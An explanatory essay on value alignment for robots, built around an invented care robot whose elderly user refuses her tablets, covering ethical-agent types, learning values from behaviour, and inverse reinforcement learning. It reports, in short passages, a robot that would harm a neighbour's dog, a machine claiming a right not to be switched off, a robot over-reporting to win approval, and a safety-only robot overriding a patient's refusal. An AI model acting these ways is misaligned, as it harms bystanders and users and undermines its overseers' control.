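# Value alignment as a design principle for robots

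## What it means to align a robot with human values

Value alignment means designing a machine so that its goals and actions fit human values. For robots that choose some of their own actions, the design principle is that makers should build them so that those choices turn out acceptably even in situations nobody foresaw. A robot here is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A value is a standard of what is good or right that guides choice, whereas a preference is only what someone wants.

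Industrial robots operated for decades without value alignment as a design principle, because engineers programmed their movements in advance and fences kept people out of reach. The need for it grew as companies began using AI models to control robots that work around people and take instructions from them in ordinary language.

### Autonomy, and why a list of commands runs out

A driverless underground train is automated. It carries out a sequence that engineers fixed beforehand and follows set rules when something unusual happens. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this train with autonomous robots, which make some decisions of their own and act on them. Autonomy comes in degrees. The least autonomous robots find a way to reach a goal that a person has set. More autonomous robots also decide how to break that goal into smaller ones. The most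 autonomous systems are assigned only to keep learning about their surroundings, but robotics mostly needs machines for a particular purpose.

The simplest household robots don't need values. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that follows a procedure its designers expect to work most of the time. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba spreads it around the living room. The designers can accept this or add a rule about messes. In Conn's second example, someone asks a much more capable robot for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and the robot cooks the owner's cat.

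A designer can inspect each action in a fixed procedure, but a robot asked to make dinner chooses its own means, any of which may do harm that nobody thought to forbid. The designer could add a rule against cooking the cat, but there would always be more harms to forbid. Testing helps with some of this, since an engineer can estimate how often a gripper will slip. But nobody can put a probability on what a robot will learn after its sale or how its owners will use it, so van Lier and colleagues separate these unknowns from ordinary uncertainty. Value alignment is one way to deal with the unknowns. It leaves the robot its autonomy but tries to guide its choices with human values, so that they should be tolerable even where no rule applies.

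### Wiener, King Midas and the Asilomar principle

The warning behind value alignment predates the term. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave it in a lecture in December 1959 and published it the following May. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* against the belief that machines produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change their course. Checkers programs had already learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

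Wiener worried that machines would carry out their instructions too literally, and he used stories about magic to explain the danger. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In a more ordinary example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot stop in time need to be certain that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation" of it. A slow machine with the wrong purpose is mostly a nuisance, because its owner can switch it off, so the warning applies mainly to machines whose actions are too fast or too final to interrupt.

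Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold but did not mean to include his food or his family. Russell told Conn that a good robot would have asked the king, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" He traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. The objective is often a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the machine tries to make as large as possible. This works in chess, where the rules define winning completely. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside the laboratory we have very little chance of stating our objectives completely and correctly. Making the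 machine more capable does not help, because it then finds more ways to satisfy a faulty objective.

The idea became a published principle in January 2017, after AI researchers met at Asilomar in California. The organisers condensed a long list of existing views into a draft, surveyed the participants, revised the draft with them in small groups and surveyed them again. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those present, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The participants came from universities and industry, so the figure measures agreement among specialists.

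Under the value alignment principle, designers should make "highly autonomous AI systems" so that "their goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values ...". A single check before a robot leaves the factory is therefore not enough. *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) reports that even some people who had signed the principle wanted to change its wording. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thought "assured" was too strong and would have accepted a promise to do our best. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, wanted to remove "highly", since even a slightly autonomous system should fit human values. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, would have extended the principle to systems that only advise a person who makes the final decision. Walsh's amendment matters most for robots, because a machine that fetches and carries can hurt someone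 even though it is only modestly autonomous.

Van Lier and colleagues go further than Bengio and hold that full alignment is impossible, in theory as well as in practice. Whoever chooses the values may not speak for everyone. A short list of values leaves much to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may fail to build a whole moral outlook, with its exceptions and background assumptions, into a machine. That last reason is a prediction about engineering and could prove wrong. The problem of who chooses is harder to avoid, because no robot can match everyone's values when people disagree about what is right. On this view, the Asilomar principle gives designers a direction to work in, but they cannot deliver the "assured" alignment it calls for.

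### A refused dose, and six things to align with

"Align with human values" still leaves open what, exactly, the robot's choices should match. An invented case makes the options easier to tell apart.

An 82-year-old woman lives alone in her own flat. Her doctor has prescribed tablets for high blood pressure, and a care robot brings them to her at eight each evening. One evening she pushes the tray back and says, "Take those away." She gives no reason. She is clear-headed, and no doctor has found her unfit to make her own decisions. Her daughter, who lives in another town and pays for the robot, has asked to hear about any missed dose. The visiting nurse who wrote the care plan scheduled the tablets for every evening but didn't specify what the robot should do if the woman refuses them. One missed dose will probably do her no harm, but a fortnight of missed doses might.

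In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, divides the problem into a technical part, how to build values into a machine, and a normative part, which values to build in. He works on the normative part and distinguishes six things a machine could align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

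If the robot follows her *instructions*, it takes the tray away and does not come back at nine, because nobody told it to. This is a small-scale example of the literalism in the Midas story.

The woman may have meant only that she was watching the news. A robot aligned with her *intentions* would work this out, or ask, and return with the tablets when the programme ended. To do this, it would need to know a lot about how people talk and how she spends her evenings. Even if it understood her intentions perfectly, that would not protect her if they were unwise.

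*Revealed preferences* are the ones that a person's behaviour shows. If a robot's log shows that a woman has skipped her Sunday dose of medicine for two months, the robot may infer that she prefers to go without it on Sundays and stop offering it. But the log would look the same if she drank wine with Sunday lunch and had heard that the two don't mix, so her behaviour alone doesn't establish what she wants. Gabriel adds that revealed preferences can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people who have had little learn to hope for little. An old woman who no longer complains of dizziness, for example, may have given up on anyone changing her prescription.

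*Informed preferences* are what she would want if she had the facts and reasoned well about them. The robot explains what the tablets do and what a missed dose risks, then offers them once more. If the tablets do make her dizzy, she might refuse even when well informed, and the robot should drop the subject and suggest a call to the doctor. But someone has to decide which facts to explain and what counts as reasoning well. People can also know the facts and still want things that harm them.

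A robot that serves her *interests* does what is good for her, even if she wants something else. If that means controlling her blood pressure, the robot keeps coaxing her and calls the nurse the same evening. But most accounts of a good life also include some control over one's own affairs, so her interests conflict. Designing the robot to serve her interests does not settle how to weigh her health against her independence.

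The remaining target is *values*, meaning what the robot morally ought to do by the standards of a person or a society. The robot might plausibly accept the woman's refusal, tell her that it will note the missed dose for the nurse, and say nothing to the daughter unless the woman agrees. This is roughly what to expect where people strongly value a patient's right to refuse. Where people regard the care of parents as the whole family's business, a robot aligned with values could call the daughter first.

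Of the six targets, only values properly take the daughter and the nurse into account. The other five concern what one person said, meant, wants or needs. They give no way to rank the woman's claim against her daughter's, and a robot in a home meets such conflicts daily. This is much of the reason Gabriel favours moral principles that cover people's interests as well as their values, and looks for fair ways for people who disagree to choose those principles. However, alignment with values is harder to check than alignment with instructions. Anyone can see whether the robot took the tray away, but the woman, the daughter and the nurse may never agree on whether it did what it ought to have done. Still, a maker who advertises an "aligned" care robot tells the buyer very little without specifying which of the six targets it means.

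### What people value and what is right

The word "values" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what people in fact value, or to ethical principles that someone can defend with reasons. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) call this a double meaning and think it matters because we learn what people value through observation but establish what is right through argument.

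Purely descriptive premises cannot establish what anyone ought to do, a problem philosophers call the gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose a robot watched carers in a thousand homes and found that most of them hide tablets in jam when someone refuses to take them. That finding alone would not establish whether the robot should do the same. Kim and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft set up to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

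One way to close the gap is to add the missing premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. Kim and colleagues accept that the inference is then valid, but ask what justifies the premise. Another is to have machines learn only from people of good character. But research on bounded ethicality has found that people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, and the judgments of professional ethicists are open to similar distortions. Kim and colleagues conclude that a machine needs independently justified principles, and that observation should supply only the facts to which those principles apply.

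The argument soundly shows that watching people is not enough, but it does not establish which principles are justified, and Kim and colleagues do not set out to defend their own selection in detail. In practice, a robot also has no access to what is right except through somebody's beliefs about it. Alignment with "values" in the second sense can still require that people have thought about those beliefs and would stand by them, and that habits like the spoonful of jam do not count as standards merely because they are common.

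### What a body adds

Most of this would also apply to a chatbot, but a person can usually ignore a chatbot's bad advice, whereas a robot acts on the world directly. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, stress that the physical world cannot be reset. Cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has already done, and a robot that abandons a request while carrying a full container still has to put the container down somewhere safe. Refusing and stopping are therefore physical acts with their own risks. When the old woman says "Take those away", the robot is holding tablets and a glass of water, and where it leaves them matters if a grandchild is coming in the morning.

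The grandchild has given the robot no command and may not know it is there. The same is true of the dog in another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, in which a robot carries a hot drink through a room. Anyone whose interests a robot's actions affect is a stakeholder, even if they don't own or command the robot. In a home, this includes guests and neighbours.

A home is also private. To find the woman and hand her a glass, the robot has to sense what goes on in her living room, and perhaps in her bedroom. Tsai and colleagues leave privacy aside except where it leads to physical harm, a reasonable limit for a paper on physical safety. A theory of value alignment cannot leave it aside, because the daughter is asking for information that the robot has gathered inside her mother's home.

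In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) observe that until recently, research on robot safety dealt mainly with avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. Collision safety is a narrower goal than alignment with human values, and it depends largely on distance, speed and force. An arm that stays ten centimetres away from every obstacle meets that standard without identifying the obstacles.

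Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. For example, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, and that it should carry a wine glass upright. Each of these rules is obvious once stated, but there are too many like them to write down.

A movement can be safe in one of these two senses and unsafe in the other. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm can touch nothing except the lamp and still drag the pitcher to the floor. Checking the arm's clearance would not reveal this danger, which comes from the cord connecting the two objects.

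A robot could meet both standards and still act wrongly. It could bring the old woman the right tablets, keep clear of her feet and spill no water on her electric blanket, and then ring her daughter against her wishes. Nobody would be injured, but whether the call was wrong depends on values, which neither kind of safety covers.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots are becoming capable enough for such questions to arise in practice. In late July 2026 Google DeepMind unveiled Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, meaning an AI model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, but this one controls the whole body. A humanoid can now walk across a room, pick up a watering can and put it in a particular bin on a low shelf (The Robot Report, *Google DeepMind says Gemini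 Robotics 2 enables full body control*, 2026). It can also tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, though DeepMind acknowledges that its robots still need to move faster. A companion model plans tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, far more than a person could approve one at a time.

Production is growing quickly, although the counts disagree. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put worldwide shipments of humanoid robots at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. A Chinese industry report, covered in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same six months. The two counts almost certainly use different definitions or methods. Counterpoint's latest figures,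 reported on 4 December in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), are more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 over the first nine months. Most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places, where most of the people a robot meets will never have given it an instruction.

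## Whether a robot must hold values or only act in line with them

A care robot could treat the 82-year-old woman well without holding any values if its designers had anticipated that a patient might refuse tablets and programmed a suitable response. Alternatively, it could hold some version of the values and work out what they require when she refuses. People call both designs "guided by values", but they differ in who does the moral thinking and when.

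### Four versions of the care robot

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four types in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, and the care robot could belong to any of them.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended them to. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The care robot also counts if its makers thought only about delivery. When the woman pushes the tray back, the robot returns to its dock with the tablets still in the open. Missing the dose may affect her blood pressure, and a visiting grandchild could find the tablets, but nobody designed the robot with either risk in mind.

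The designers of an *implicit ethical agent* build ethical considerations into it. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount because engineers built it to, though it has no concept of honesty. The care robot's designers might write a rule for refusals: the robot takes the tray away, locks up the tablets, records the missed dose for the nurse, and tells the daughter only if the woman agrees. The robot then protects the woman's privacy, although nothing in its software represents privacy.

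An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles and works out what they require in a particular situation, even when they conflict. This care robot has duties to protect the woman's health and to respect her decisions, and some way of weighing the two. It accepts a single refusal, but after ten refusals in a fortnight it asks whether it may call the nurse. Moor says such machines act "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it.

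A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), as a normal adult does. If such a care robot rang the daughter without her mother's knowledge, the mother could reasonably blame it. There is no good evidence that any existing robot is a full ethical agent.

The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents, the middle two types, is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that they may differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had principles. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, point out that "ethical" also means different things for the two types. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably, whereas an explicit one reasons about ethics, possibly badly. Cave and colleagues therefore distinguish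 *ethically aligned* machines from machines capable of *ethical reasoning*, and a robot can be either without being the other.

Some ethical reasoning is trivial. Cave and colleagues imagine a machine that watches a patient through a camera, estimates her blood sugar and offers insulin at a fixed threshold. Estimating blood sugar this way is difficult, but the ethical part is a single rule that somebody else chose. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker types of ethical agent are not agents at all. That may matter for blame, but whatever designers call the machine, they still have to choose between giving it a fixed rule and having it weigh duties.

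Explicit ethical agents were rare until recently. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield reported that the only examples were a handful of laboratory prototypes. AI models that direct robots have since made such agents easier to approximate. A model that receives written rules and applies them to a new scene at least acts as if it had principles.

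### Why build a robot that reasons about right and wrong

Moor thought designers should aim for explicit agents. Full agents might never exist, and he considered implicit ones too modest a goal as robots gained autonomy. The usual argument for explicit agents is that designers cannot foresee every situation, so the robot needs some way to judge the ones they missed.

Cave and colleagues accept only part of this argument. The control system of an automated factory may meet endlessly varied conditions, but if the only moral requirement is to stop the machines when a person walks in, engineers can write that rule in full. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when ethicists cannot state a complete rule and there are too many morally different situations to list. Their main example is the conflict between protecting a patient's health and respecting her autonomy, which the care robot also faces.

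In Poulsen and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas argued that implicit rules were enough for the healthcare robots of the time, because a patient's needs and requests are facts that a robot can detect. This seems right for the first refused dose. It is less convincing if the woman sounds confused after a fall, or agrees on Monday that her daughter may know and changes her mind on Tuesday. Engineers could write a rule for each of these cases, but not for every combination. Rosas made an exception for robots meant to make patients feel cared for, which might need some moral reasoning within a limited domain.

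The other main argument is that people sometimes need to know a robot's reasons as well as its results. People hold one another to account by asking for reasons, then disputing the answers or demanding an apology. Cave and colleagues compare two medical systems. One only recommends patients for a particular cancer treatment, and people can come to trust it if fewer patients die and fewer receive unnecessary treatment. The other manages all the treatment in a hospital and has to decide which patients come first. No simple measure of outcomes can show whether it decided well, so people need to know its reasons. Moor similarly preferred to judge a robot by its justifications, because people disagree too much for their verdicts to serve as a standard.

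The nurse might ask the care robot why it waited for ten refusals. An implicit agent could give a reason that its designers had stored with the rule, which would be enough for the cases they foresaw. An explicit agent could explain how it weighed the duties in a new case, but Cave and colleagues add that the explanation has to reflect the process that produced the decision. Otherwise the nurse would hear a plausible story instead of the actual reason. They also concede that a capacity for moral reasoning does not guarantee good conduct, since people who have it regularly behave badly.

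### Consciousness, safety and other objections

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma distinguishes agents such as people and dogs, which perform acts, from things like trees, which only grow leaves. Of these, he says, only people can deliberate on reasons. He also argues that an artificial moral agent would need something like consciousness. Van Lier and colleagues draw on this argument. Because there is no agreed account of consciousness, they doubt that engineers can build robots that hold human values rather than only act in line with them. They add that a robot free to choose its own moral standards might not choose ours.

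Moor argues that a chess program plays well without being conscious because it has the necessary information and processes it properly, and he sees no reason why ethics must be different. People may need free will to resist temptation, but engineers can build robots without temptation. In *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) makes the stronger claim that an entity without consciousness could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and so could plausibly be a moral agent.

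Behdadi and Munthe find this debate conceptually confused and of little practical use. They would ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency. For the care robot, the question would be whether to let it decide when to call the nurse. Himma's argument, if it succeeds, rules out full ethical agents but not software that weighs two duties. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who develop such software, are content that it cannot bear responsibility, because they want the blame for its mistakes to fall on its designers and builders.

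A different objection is that nobody needs artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) define these as robots that reason morally about more than safety, without a person's real-time input. They observe that engineers made lawnmowers safer with guards and lift doors safer with sensors, without giving either machine morals. A machine can also work where lives are at stake without taking a moral role. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. If a machine is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where people use it.

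Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that calling a robot "moral" will lead people to believe it cares about them. They would instead call the machines "safe robots" and place a moratorium on selling any that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. But they argue that safety is not enough when a robot could prevent harm by stepping in, when it must choose between the safety of two people, or when safety conflicts with another value. In their example of such a conflict, a robot built only for safety might try to make sure that a patient always takes her medicine, even if she has decided not to.

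This shows that the care robot's designers must consider more than safety, but not that the robot must do so itself, since the designers could write a rule for refusals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins face a similar difficulty with their own example, in which an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They use it to show how hard it is to tell a good robot from a bad one. But the robot will either fetch the wine or not, so somebody has to decide which it should do, even if the robot does no moral reasoning. The two sides actually disagree about how much designers should decide in advance rather than leave to the robot.

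Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which designers fix the safety measures and the robot makes ethical choices only within them. His example is a powered wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control before a collision. Under this plan, a care robot would never leave tablets within a child's reach, but it could adjust how often it repeats an offer to suit the woman's values. The plan depends on a narrow definition of safety, because if taking the tablets counts as a safety measure, the robot will override her refusal every time.

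Cave and colleagues think ethical reasoning is worth pursuing but warn that it brings risks of its own:

- A robot may reason its way to an unacceptable conclusion from false information or flawed training examples, and someone who tampered with it could exploit its talent for persuasive explanations.
- A widely sold robot may spread its programmers' values among people who do not share them.
- A sufficiently sophisticated machine may acquire moral claims of its own, such as a claim not to be switched off.
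- People may lose moral skills they no longer practise. Hospital staff who leave a robot to decide when to press a patient about her medicine may never learn to judge it themselves, and the robot will hand over only the hardest cases.

They admit that machines without ethical reasoning also fail, and that such reasoning might make some of them more resilient. Fixed rules can also spread one group's values as widely as ethical reasoning can. Formosa and Ryan answer the worry that robots could have moral claims by limiting the machines, since a robot with narrow moral abilities and no consciousness would have no important moral status. They say the danger of people losing skills calls for caution about which tasks to hand over, but does not justify a ban. They name care work as an area for such caution, so their reply offers the least support to makers of care robots.

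### Copying people or meeting a standard

A robot that reasons about values needs a source for them, and "human-like" is an ambiguous goal. An engineer could program a robot to be honest, with the usual exceptions for cases such as a murderer asking where someone is, or to be only as honest as the average person. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) use this example in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* to distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Mimetic* alignment imitates what people do, prefer or say about values. *Anchored* alignment ties the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values such as honesty, fairness and health, which are worth having for their own sake. They call an anchored system that also uses some imitation *hybrid*.

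A purely mimetic care robot, which only copies what people do, will hide refused tablets in jam if most carers do. Inferring what the robot ought to do from what carers actually do is what Kim and colleagues call the naturalistic fallacy, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the premise needed to close the gap, that machines ought to have our values, is self-defeating, because people do not even want to have all the values they observe in others. A machine that faithfully imitated people would also reproduce particular failings. In experiments, for example, people who cheated tended to forget inconvenient facts afterwards.

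Kim and colleagues conceded in their 2021 paper that a machine can learn from examples without committing the fallacy, particularly if independent principles validate what it learns. Whether the objection applies depends largely on what the machine is learning.

Learning facts is unproblematic. The care robot can learn that the woman watches the news at eight and usually accepts her tablets afterwards, without concluding anything about what is right. Learning customs is usually acceptable too, if a principle explains why they matter. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. They use the term "demon wheelchair" for what the same method might have produced on a crowded New York pavement, where pedestrians are less considerate. The designers had already made an ethical judgment when they chose whom the wheelchair would watch.

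Moral opinions are a harder case. The Andersons trained a system on the judgments of professional ethicists, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, who treated the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics. Ethicists' biases are a good reason to distrust the data, but that objection is separate from the fallacy, which is to treat facts about opinion as proof of what is right. Careful opinions could still be fallible evidence of what is right, but the designer would then have to defend the premise that thoughtful people tend to be right.

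Simply counting opinions is much weaker. One project used responses to the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for driverless cars, to find the option that ranked highest across voters. Kim and colleagues illustrate how the winner of a vote can be wrong with Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, where delegates voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. Any method that treats conduct as right merely because it is common or popular therefore commits the naturalistic fallacy, but a robot can still learn a good deal from people without committing it.

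Anchoring also has difficulties. One principle that Kim and colleagues propose, generalisation, requires that someone's reasons for an action be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. A thief takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

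The same test gives a less certain answer when a carer hides tablets in jam because the woman refuses the tablets and will eat the jam without suspicion. If every carer did this for the same reasons, patients might grow suspicious, and observation could help to find out whether they would. But if most carers already do it and patients still eat the jam, the plan may pass the test. The objection would then have to come from another of Kim and colleagues' principles, respect for autonomy, so the quality of an anchored robot's decisions is limited by the set of principles its designers choose.

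There is still a practical reason to ask more of a robot than of an average carer. Cave and colleagues note that a small but systematic mistake becomes serious when a manufacturer repeats it across the world. A robot model that is a little too quick to ring relatives affects every home that has one, not just the few families a single carer works with.

### Robots that want approval

In *What if*, a paper about robots that set themselves new goals, Rolf and Crook doubt that designers can supply a complete standard in advance. One of their imagined robots notices that its owner dislikes the neighbours' barking dog and decides to silence it, perhaps by injuring or killing it. Rolf and Crook suggest giving such robots social motives, including empathy and a need for acceptance, alongside more basic ones such as keeping themselves running. The robots would learn from people's reactions and avoid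 conduct that drove people away.

People learn much of their ethics this way, and Rolf and Crook accept that the robots could acquire human faults as well. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and the Stanford prison experiment as evidence that people can adopt unethical behavior under social pressure. They do not recommend building robots with human-level autonomy and adaptability, but they conclude that if robots ever reach that level, we may have to accept "human-comparable flaws".

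Their examples support only the narrower claim that it is dangerous for a robot to learn ethics through approval, and a robot could be highly autonomous without learning that way. But a company may be tempted to use approval as a training signal. If the daughter thanked a care robot each time it reported on her mother, and the robot learned from her thanks, it would soon report more. The mother's annoyance might count for less if she rarely expressed it.

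### When people follow robots

Robots also influence people. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely more on a robot that seems aware of human values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, which are humanoid heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the participant chose which of two words better described a set of images representing a value. Both robots then gave their answers, and the participant could keep or change the original choice. The researchers had used an online survey to pick images that fitted both words about equally well, so neither answer was clearly correct.

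In a separate task, the robots described pictures. The "value-aware" robot connected them to human experience. For example, it said of a picture of a parent and child that it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you. The other robot commented on visual features such as the pastel colours. When the researchers later explained value awareness, 82.4% of participants correctly identified which robot was meant to be value-aware.

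Participants did not rely significantly more on the value-aware robot. They changed their answer in 2.83% of trials when only that robot disagreed with them and in 1.02% when only the other one did. When both disagreed, they switched in 22.73% of trials and also took longer to answer. These percentages amount to about three, one and fifteen changed answers, respectively. With so few switches, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of value awareness. It also had no human advisers for comparison, so it cannot show whether two people would have swayed participants more than two robots did.

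Participants rated the value-aware robot as more loyal, at 4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale. They also looked at it more than at the other one, but the difference was significant only while the value-aware robot was describing a picture. Yet its awareness consisted of a few warm remarks about parenthood and other human experiences, which the researchers had written in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins feared that the word "moral" would lead people to credit robots with feelings they lack, and in this study the scripted remarks were enough to make a robot seem more loyal.

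## Learning what people value from what they do and say

Few people could write down a reward function for their own lives, and the 82-year-old woman should not have to. Her care robot can instead watch the choices she makes all day. The standard method for learning from choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a machine a reward function, and it learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

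A robot could also copy what people do, which is enough for some tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function is more useful than copying when the machine has to work somewhere new or do better than the person it learned from. If a robot copied a woman's movements around her own kitchen, those movements wouldn't work in her daughter's. If it had learned that she likes strong tea and hates waste, it could make her a cup in either kitchen.

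### From a choice to a reward function

The robot starts with several hypotheses about what the person values and gives each one a probability. It also needs a rule that connects values to choices. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best action for their values, but a single absent-minded moment breaks it. A common alternative, which comes from psychology and econometrics, assumes only that people tend to choose what they value:

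P(a|θ) ∝ exp(βQ(a,θ))

Here θ is what the person values, Q(a,θ) scores how well action a serves those values, and P(a|θ) is the probability that she chooses that action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot calculates exp(βQ) for each available action and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that she becomes indifferent to the scores as β approaches zero and perfectly rational as β grows without limit.

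Suppose the robot offers to bring the woman her cup, and she fetches it herself. The robot has two hypotheses, "values independence" and "values ease", each with a probability of 0.5. Fetching the cup fits independence, and accepting the offer fits ease. Under each hypothesis, the action that fits scores 1 and the other scores 0.

With β = 2, a woman who values independence fetches her own cup with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. A woman who values ease does so with probability 0.12. When the robot sees her fetch the cup, it multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of that action under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability that she values independence is now 0.88.

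| β | Probability of fetching the cup if she values independence | Probability of fetching it if she values ease | Probability of independence after she fetches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

At β = 0.5 the robot learns less, because a woman who values ease would also fetch the cup fairly often. The robot would have to see the cup fetched on four mornings to become as confident as it was after one morning at β = 2.

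The robot cannot observe β, so engineers have to set or estimate it. This is hard because the prediction depends only on β multiplied by Q. A woman who cares a great deal about independence but chooses carelessly behaves the same as one who cares a little and chooses carefully.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

The last row of the table describes a woman who reliably picks the action that serves her values worse. If the robot assumes β = −2 and sees her fetch the cup, it concludes that she probably values ease and is bad at getting it. This absurd explanation predicts her behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one, because someone with β = 2 who values independence and someone with β = −2 who values ease both fetch the cup with probability 0.88. If the robot considers the two values of β equally likely, its probability that she values independence stays at 0.5 however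 many mornings it watches her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the reward function. They assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more observations cannot help.

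When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the woman wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, or that she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. The true explanation is probably longer because it would have to describe each of her biases and how strong it is, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it.

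An engineer can exclude the reversed explanation by requiring β to be positive. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but the robot did not learn it from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions* and compare the need for them to the gap between "is" and "ought".

A positive β does not deal with ordinary mistakes either, because the formula treats errors as random, so that they should cancel out over time, but many human errors are systematic. Suppose the woman refuses her evening tablets because she wrongly believes that she takes them at lunch. She will refuse them every evening, and the robot will become increasingly confident that she does not want them.

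There are several ways round the result, and each adds information or assumptions from outside the observed behaviour:

- Engineers can model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's preferences.
- They can start with the noisy-choice formula and let the robot adjust its model of the planner to fit a person who makes systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann regard an early attempt at this as promising.
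- They can try to identify the assumptions that people share when they judge one another, since people often agree about who is being irrational.
- They can look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and think that her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his manner that he has the better hand. Her call is the same in both cases, but the reasoning behind it is different. For a real person, this would require knowing what the activity in her brain means.

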